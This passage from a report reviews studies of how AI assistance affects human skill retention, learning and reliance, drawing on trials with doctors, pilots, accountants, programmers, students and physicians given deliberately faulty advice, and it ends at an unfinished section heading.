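A study from Japan does not fit this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors also worked without AI during a period when the centre was using it. Their unaided detection did not decline in 4,712 matched colonoscopies, and doctors with high detection rates at the start improved. However, doctors may get better over three years for other reasons, which could mask a loss. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,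 welcomes the result but notes that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

None of the three studies had a comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout. Such a group in Poland would have shown whether the new patients alone lowered detection. Large controlled comparisons are feasible. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities, of which 42 had received AI devices and 97 served as controls. Detection rose with the devices, but that is assisted performance. Sánchez seems right that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting any loss in unassisted performance is. A temporary drop in unassisted performance while AI is in use remains plausible, but a permanent loss of skill in colonoscopy has little support so far.

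### Which skills pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and some of their skills last much better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

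Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew fairly well by hand. Without the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases on arrival, compared with 1 of 48 with full automation. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 ever practised flying this way. They had more difficulty when they had to abandon a landing, and made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases under one of the two manual conditions.

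The pilots found it harder to navigate without the flight computer. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with about 730 feet for their errors on arrival when flying by hand. All 16 had learned this kind of navigation thoroughly in training, but none had practised it recently. They also had more frequent and more serious problems recognising three instrument faults that the researchers introduced with the warning system disabled.

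The pilots' minds also wandered more with automation. When asked roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on full automation and 7 per cent when flying entirely by hand. Performance on the mental tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively supervise the automation. In the model, checking an AI's work closely could count as practice, so *u* need not be limited to cases done without AI.

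Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot show that they declined. It compares different skills in the same people, which rules out the possibility that they were simply poor pilots. The 1971 experiment provides the missing before-and-after comparison, but for pilots who had stopped flying altogether. Both studies suggest that hand–eye skills last better than the other skills tested. This is a concern for office work, because a claims handler, for example, hardly uses hand–eye skills, and nearly everything she does resembles the tasks on which the pilots struggled.

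### Accountants without their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a firm whose managers discontinued a program for fixed-assets accounting, which tracks buildings, equipment and similar assets as they lose value. The accountants had used the program for more than a decade, according to Lenharo, and without it they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The program was conventional software, not AI. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this "latent deskilling", because staff lose the skill while the system is running but the loss becomes apparent only when the system stops.

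In their 2023 account, the researchers describe a vicious circle in which a reliable program makes both accountants and managers complacent. The accountants then pay less attention to what the program does, let their own knowledge lapse and check its output less carefully. One accountant told them that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". People who understand less of the work have more reason to leave it to the program. In the model *u* was fixed, but here it falls as *K* falls, so skill ends up lower than in the table.

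Unlike the colonoscopy figures, a case study can trace how a loss came about and how it affected the organisation. This one also had a natural withdrawal test, since the firm removed the software. But the study has no measure of the accountants' skills beforehand, so nobody can say how much they lost. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also use "skill erosion" for knowledge that people never developed, so the case may include some never-skilling. They chose the firm because something had gone wrong there, which means the case cannot show how common such losses are.

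### Why people may not notice

Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still thought highly of the software and felt that complacency had simply caught his team off guard. He adds that organisations with annual or quarterly targets favour whatever improves short-term results, so concerns about expertise remain abstract until a problem occurs.

The person losing the skill is in no better position to notice, because her daily work shows only her assisted performance. Her unaided skill changes little from month to month, and she would need some of the knowledge that is fading to judge whether she could still do the work. A handler who reads a well-reasoned refusal and agrees with every line may easily believe she could have written it.

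Lenharo cites a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey does not show how many of them have lost skills, because people may misjudge whether their own skills have declined.

### Measuring retained skill

The direct way to measure retained skill is a withdrawal test, which compares people's performance without AI before they start using it and after it is taken away. An insurer could give its handlers 40 closed claims with known correct outcomes before it introduces an assistant, and another 40 of equal difficulty a year later, without the assistant. If half the handlers start with one set and half with the other, any difference in difficulty between the sets would not bias the measured change in skill. Using prepared files also avoids the Polish study's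 problem of changing cases.

Some of the files should be unusual, and the insurer should score them separately. Suppose a handler gets 30 of 32 ordinary claims right both times, but her score on the eight unusual ones falls from seven to three. Her total drops only from 37 to 33 out of 40, but she now gets fewer than half as many of the unusual claims right, and those are the claims on which the assistant is most likely to fail.

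Each handler should record her own answer, and how sure she is of it, before consulting anyone, so that skill can be separated from confidence. Effort is harder to separate, because people often try harder in a test than in everyday work. A good test result shows that a handler can still work well without AI, but only her everyday work without it shows whether she does. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Where the tool switches itself off on certain days, as in Poland, routine records already contain both.

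The test should also come soon after AI is withdrawn and be repeated after a few weeks of unaided work. A handler who is back to her old score by the second day probably hadn't been trying. If she needs two months, she had forgotten something and has learned it again. Researchers can't tell either handler from one who lost nothing if they only have an average over the whole period, like the one for the last phase in Norway.

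## Failing to acquire a skill while working with AI

Never-skilling means not learning a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. A new claims handler who sends out letters drafted by an AI assistant may never learn to tell a burst pipe from a gradual leak. Mis-skilling means learning wrong habits or beliefs from faulty AI output. If the assistant treats every stain under a sink as a gradual leak, the handler may adopt that rule and apply it even when working without the assistant. She might then be less likely to ask for help than a handler who had learned nothing, because she would be confident in her wrong answer.

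The insurer can detect deskilling by comparing an experienced handler's unassisted results with her earlier ones. This doesn't work for a newcomer, because her unassisted results may well improve during her first year even if she would have learned more without the assistant. The insurer has to compare her results with those of similar newcomers who trained without it.

The model of practice and decay suggests that newcomers have more to lose from using AI than experienced workers do. Suppose two handlers each do one claim in five without AI, and the invented rates are the same as before. After a year, the experienced handler's skill has fallen from 0.83 to 0.71. The newcomer's has risen from 0 to 0.19, but it would have reached 0.64 if she had done every claim without AI. The model leaves out anything people may learn from the work they do with AI.

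Researchers have tested never-skilling much more than mis-skilling. In the two trials described next, the assistant could supply correct answers on request, so participants had little faulty output to learn from. The closest evidence on mis-skilling is Glickman and Sharot's experiment, in which people picked up a network's bias and showed it even in answers they gave before seeing the network's.

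### Why effort and errors help people learn

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, the change that lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews evidence that either can improve without the other. Conditions that make practice feel harder often produce more durable learning. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call these "desirable difficulties".

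A new claims handler who works without AI has to recall what the policy excludes, which makes it easier to remember next time. She also has to judge whether her reasons hold up. When a surveyor's report contradicts her, she looks for the step where she went wrong. If the AI drafts the whole letter, she can skip all of this. The letter may be better than one she would have written, so a manager who reads only the letters will think she is learning quickly.

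Difficulty doesn't always help. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high after direct feedback as after questions that only prompted reflection. Beginners often couldn't act on the questions. A newcomer who doesn't know where to start probably learns little from being left alone with a file.

### Software engineers and a new library

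*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with software engineers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Of the 58 crowd workers who were sent the study, 53 completed it and the researchers disqualified one, leaving 52, half of them with an AI assistant. The assistant was a GPT-4o chat window that could see a participant's code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

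The engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is large by either figure, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the engineers without AI ran out of time.

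The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, so they got more practice. The theory of desirable difficulties would predict this, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance. Engineers also need debugging skills to catch mistakes in AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

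| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
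| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 per cent. The ranking within each half means very little because the groups are so small; the best score comes from two people.

Participants took the quiz minutes after finishing the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference would have remained a month later. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand over the coding to AI. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The trial is therefore better evidence about professionals learning a new tool than about people entering a profession. The Decoder, a news site, suggests that agents could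 make the effect worse because they need less human involvement, but the trial did not test agents.

### Fractions and reading comprehension

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 people to see whether AI also makes people give up sooner. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

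Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers, so that group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions.

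Liu and colleagues corrected this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI group got its assistant. Exclusions were then about equal between the groups, leaving 585 people. The solve rate was 71 per cent after AI and 77 per cent without it (p = 0.019), so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the final problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

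The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Among the 168 people analysed, the solve rate was 0.76 for those who had worked with AI beforehand and 0.89 for those who had not. This time the AI group also skipped significantly more questions, 8 per cent against 1 per cent. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence that AI lowers later performance is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it makes people give up.

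Missed practice could explain these results, since the control group had just worked through a series of problems that many in the AI group had not solved for themselves. But adults usually learned fractions long ago, and their answers had no consequences, so some may have lost interest when the help disappeared. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. It would amount to never-skilling only if it persisted or built up.

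### Answers or hints in school mathematics

Bastani and colleagues (2025) varied the kind of AI help students received in a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. According to Fan, students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version of the same model instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

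The trial randomly assigned students to get answers or hints, so differences between students who prefer one or the other cannot explain the result. It also clearly shows that good output can reveal little about learning. The hint group's practice scores more than doubled, yet Fan reports no gain in the exam.

Schools that rely on unsupervised work may not notice that students are learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses data from an online learning platform before and after ChatGPT's release. On problems that AI can readily solve, students' later results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. In the unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent relative to problems that AI cannot readily solve. The most likely explanation is that students were using AI in those tests too.

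Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping adults from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did, despite a more explicit warning. They then moved to a platform with screen recording, where they could verify that nobody cheated. An insurer that emails its trainees a test and asks them not to use the assistant should expect similar trouble.

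### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI while learning raised students' scores on a test taken without it. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On the test, taken straight afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 per cent, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.021).

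A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068). Essays they wrote that day without AI also received somewhat higher marks. The immediate gain may be overstated, because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out those who admitted doing so, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no cheating in the second session, so the result from a week later does not have this problem.

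Both groups spent about the same time on the assignment, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The students also had a reason to learn, since each correct test answer earned them a ticket in a prize draw. Shen and Tamkin's engineers received a flat fee, which gave them a reason to finish quickly. This may account for much of the difference between the two trials, because AI freed time in both, but only the students had to stay and could gain by spending that time studying. Like the engineers, a claims handler whose manager counts closed files has a reason to use the freed time to finish sooner instead of studying.

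Positive results are also more common than the trials with engineers and fractions suggest. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations. But many such studies used AI that researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average may not hold for an ordinary assistant. Fan adds that only 21 per cent of the 56 studies in one review were large enough to meet a minimum standard of statistical power.

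The best evidence from a workplace comes from a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). Shen and Tamkin report that agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues on average. Yao (2026) explains in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it. The outages were unplanned withdrawal tests that the agents could not prepare for, and the result suggests that they had learned something from the assistant's advice.

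Speed is only part of good support work, and some of the gain may come from experience rather than the assistant. Support work may also be unusually easy to learn from, because an agent in a chat often finds out within minutes whether a suggested answer solved the customer's problem.

Autor and colleagues (2026; also described by Yao) ran a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which AI improved the documents that lawyers drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. An average effect of zero can therefore hide trainees who are falling behind.

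### Competitive programmers

Most trials last less than an hour and a half, so Yao looked for traces of AI use over a longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from a pattern in users' practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

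Codeforces rates its users by their contest results. Yao looked for these users on the finals rosters of two international competitions that ban AI. Among users Yao did not find there, each standard deviation increase in the strength of the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain. Users on the rosters showed no clear relationship. At the finals of one of the competitions, contestants who had started competing since AI coding tools appeared did better if their practice had shifted towards the pattern, but this result is based on 67 people and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.055).

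Yao's explanation is that people can use AI to practise harder or to avoid practising. Qualifying rounds without AI keep out those who avoided practice, so among the people who remain, more AI use goes with more skill. If this is right, an employer could have two trainees who do equally good work with AI but differ greatly in what they know, and a test without AI would reveal the difference.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Users' practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on the problems that AI handled worst. The pattern may therefore reflect something other than AI. When Yao included less active users, the pattern was also associated with smaller rating gains among people on the rosters, which the explanation does not predict.

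### Why usage style does not prove cause

People mostly did well when they used AI for explanations or hints and still did the thinking that the later test required, but did badly when they took finished answers. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI write for them produced first essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's. These students made up 9 per cent of AI users, probably only six or seven people.

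However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and the choice may reflect differences that already existed. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the later solve rate was 0.65 for people who had asked mainly for answers and 0.76 for those who had asked for hints. But it was 0.89 for the 37 people in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant, compared with 0.77 for the control group, which also worked without AI. Those 37 people were therefore probably more able or more determined to begin with. A test before the experiment had shown no significant difference between the groups, but it consisted of three easy problems.

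The four engineers in the bottom row of the table repeatedly asked the assistant for fixes, took the longest and scored lowest. Relying on the fixes may have kept them from learning, or they may have asked for so many because they were already struggling.

Experiments that assign a style of help at random avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered some learners away from asking for answers, including the school trial by Bastani and colleagues. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the assistant but did not improve their exam results, as one would expect if pasting were partly a sign of low motivation.

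The kind of help therefore seems to matter, and selection does not explain all the differences between users. The mechanism remains uncertain. As Fan points out, researchers can assign an interface that gives hints but cannot control how learners think while using it. One learner may click through the hints until the answer appears, while another checks a complete solution line by line. The most favourable result Fan reports comes from learners doing the whole task themselves. In a trial with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

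### Entry-level jobs

People learn much of a profession in their first jobs, so never-skilling can also happen when nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement of workers. Fan cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who found that junior hiring had declined at firms that adopted AI. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has also fallen.

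Whether AI caused these declines is disputed. It is a plausible cause, since the gap appears in the jobs and firms where people use AI most. But many of the exposed jobs are in software, where firms hired heavily when interest rates were low and cut back when they rose. Firms that want to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so cutbacks hurt people looking for a first job whatever the reason for them. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect whom they hire. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment at their own firm.

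If interest rates explain the drop in junior hiring, hiring should recover when firms expand again, and only a few years' worth of recruits would miss out on training. If firms are replacing junior work with AI, they may not need to resume hiring juniors, and fewer people would get the practice that prepares them for senior roles. Economists have begun to model this possibility. Firms might also stop hiring juniors before AI can do the work, because they expect that it soon will.

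Junior workers may keep their jobs but get less practice. Yao cites a study of robotic surgery by Beane (2019), in which the expert surgeon controlled the operation from a console and needed less help from trainees. The trainees still had their posts, but the approved way of learning surgery no longer worked, and some found other ways to learn.

In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most software developers said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, junior developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because they had already got an answer from AI. They still asked about business rules and the overall design. These are the developers' impressions. Basic questions used to show senior developers what a newcomer did not yet understand,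 though having fewer of them may suit everyone on a busy day.

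## Independent judgement and reliance on AI advice

A claims handler judges a claim independently if her verdict depends on the evidence, so that different facts would have led her to a different verdict even with the same AI recommendation. Her verdict on this claim alone cannot show whether she judged it independently, because it doesn't show what she would have decided if the facts had been different.

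Suppose the AI recommends refusing the burst-pipe claim, and the handler refuses it because the photographs show years of corrosion around the joint. She would have paid if they had shown a clean split. She has judged for herself and happens to agree with the AI, as two competent people reading the same file usually would. A colleague refuses a similar claim without opening the photographs, because the AI recommends refusal, yet his letter could have exactly the same wording as hers.

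Disagreeing with an AI's advice is no more proof of independent judgement than agreeing with it. A claims handler who dislikes the software may reject its advice on principle, and another may pay every claim under £500 to avoid complaints, whatever the software recommends. Someone who always did the opposite of what the AI recommended would depend on it as completely as someone who always followed it.

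An insurer could run the test with pairs of prepared files. In one pair, the recommendation is the same but a decisive fact differs, so the handler's verdict should change. In another, the facts are the same but the recommendations are opposite, so her verdict should usually stay the same. Advice from a reliable system is still some evidence, though, and can reasonably decide a close case. The test assumes that she sees the facts, but she may not if she works from a summary the AI wrote.

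### Two rates that measure reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to Sánchez. A handler can have this bias for weeks without making a mistake, as long as the system is right.

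To measure reliance, someone has to know what the handler would have decided without the advice. Take 100 claims on which she must either pay or refuse. She and the AI are both right on 60 and both wrong on 5. Only she is right on 10, and only the AI is right on 25. Two rates then describe her reliance:

- Correct switching: of the 25 claims on which only the AI is right, the share on which she adopts its answer.
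- Correct resistance: of the 10 claims on which only she is right, the share on which she keeps her own.

A low rate of correct switching means under-reliance, and a low rate of correct resistance means over-reliance. The table shows how many claims she gets right with different habits.

| Claims | Number | Ignores the AI | Always follows it | Switches in 20 of 25, holds firm in 4 of 10 | Switches in 20 of 25, holds firm in 8 of 10 |
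|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only she is right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Only the AI is right | 25 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total right | 100 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 88 |

If the handler switches to the AI's answer on 20 of the 25 claims where only the AI is right, and holds firm on 4 of the 10 where only she is right, she does far better than she would alone but still finishes one claim below the AI. To beat it, she has to hold firm on at least 6 of the 10, which she can only do by telling the two kinds of disagreement apart. If she followed the AI equally often in both kinds, she would score between 70 and 85, at best matching the AI.

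Managers usually look at the acceptance rate, which would barely separate the last two habits in the table. The handler who scores 88 resists twice as much wrong advice as the one who scores 84, but she ends up agreeing with the AI on 87 claims, while the other handler agrees on 91.

Evaluating an AI by either rate assumes that the AI's task is what matters. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations of clinical tools based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. An assistant may help a handler most by finding the right clause in the policy, whatever she thinks of its verdict. The rates are still the best way to describe what she does with the verdict.

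### How people and AI perform together

The 84 in the example is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

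The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent.

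Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. That fits the hotel reviews, where people's 55 per cent accuracy was barely better than chance and they had little knowledge to correct the AI with. It also fits the table, where any result above 85 comes from judging correctly who is right when the person and the AI disagree.

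People often take results like these as evidence of over-reliance, which explains why the pair doesn't do better than the AI but not why it does worse. A person who accepted every recommendation would score exactly what the AI scores. If the pair does worse on a task with right and wrong answers, the person must have under-relied on the AI, turning down right advice more often than she corrected wrong advice.

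Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the systems in these experiments were simple classifiers that predate current language models. The results also varied widely. About 85 per cent of the comparisons involved choosing between fixed options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but there were only 34 such comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

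The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI only. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with similar results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured how the AI did alone. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The team also left out preprints, so the newest models are probably scarce in the sample.

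The two syntheses reach different results on explanations. In the older one, explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference. In the newer one, working with AI rather than alone helped people more when the AI explained its advice. This may be because language models give more useful explanations than classifiers, but the experiments also differ in many other ways, and the team treats the comparison as exploratory.

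Some of the clearest cases of under-reliance come from medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model improves physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 physicians who took part. Those with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. However, physicians had to prompt the model themselves, so some may never have received advice that would have helped them.

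Margondai and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although a radiologist and an AI looking at the same scan are likely to be misled by some of the same features.

### When the advice is wrong

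Averages do not show how people respond when the AI is wrong, so researchers plant errors in its advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

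Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. Right suggestions presumably helped the radiologists, so these gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. Even so, the most experienced group rated more than half of the images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a commercial product, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

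*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of the same idea with a language model, in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

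NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* compares physicians who were offered error-free advice from ChatGPT with physicians whose advice contained errors in half of the cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT. Blinded reviewers gave the first group an average of 84.9 per cent for their reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group named the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second. Because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice the average.

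The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that faulty advice is worse than good advice, but not whether the physicians given three faulty recommendations would have done better with none. A simulated study with 223 health professionals included that comparison. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support helped a great deal, and incorrect support reduced accuracy to significantly below what the professionals achieved unaided.

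*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups received faulty advice because the trial was designed to test a remedy for automation bias. It therefore cannot show whether physicians are harder or easier to mislead with a better model.

A better system may lead people to check its advice less. Margondai and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Bainbridge similarly argues that frequent alarms keep an operator experienced, though in the recruiting experiment visible mistakes kept people attentive. In a later experiment, management consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per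 cent faster than those without it on work the AI could do well, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task just beyond its ability.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for delegating part of a task while still thinking about the result, although the term usually covers both kinds of behaviour.

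Their three experiments used puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short rationale.

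In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. The 238 people who had it solved 71.0 per cent of the puzzles on which it was accurate and 31.5 per cent of those on which it was faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people without it, at 77 points out of 100 against 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

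The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often people gave up a right answer. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles concerned, and people asked the chatbot about only 53 per cent of them. If the whole loss came from those consultations, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100. People gave its wrong answer in about 80 of every 100. In the other 53 or so of those 80, they would probably have been wrong anyway, since the chatbot gave the mistake that people tend to make by themselves. In the 100-claim example, these cases belong with the claims on which both the person and the AI are wrong.

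Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers. Across the three experiments, they count 73.2 per cent of consultations with a faulty chatbot as surrender because the person gave the chatbot's answer. Some of those people may have read the rationale closely and found it convincing. The experiments give good evidence that faulty advice lowers accuracy, but weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

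In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy overall but barely changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which was 72 per cent of the time with the limit and 75 per cent without it. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. People can therefore tell right answers from wrong ones much better than they normally do, at least when they get feedback within seconds, although these participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

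### A hotline whose staff overrode faulty scores

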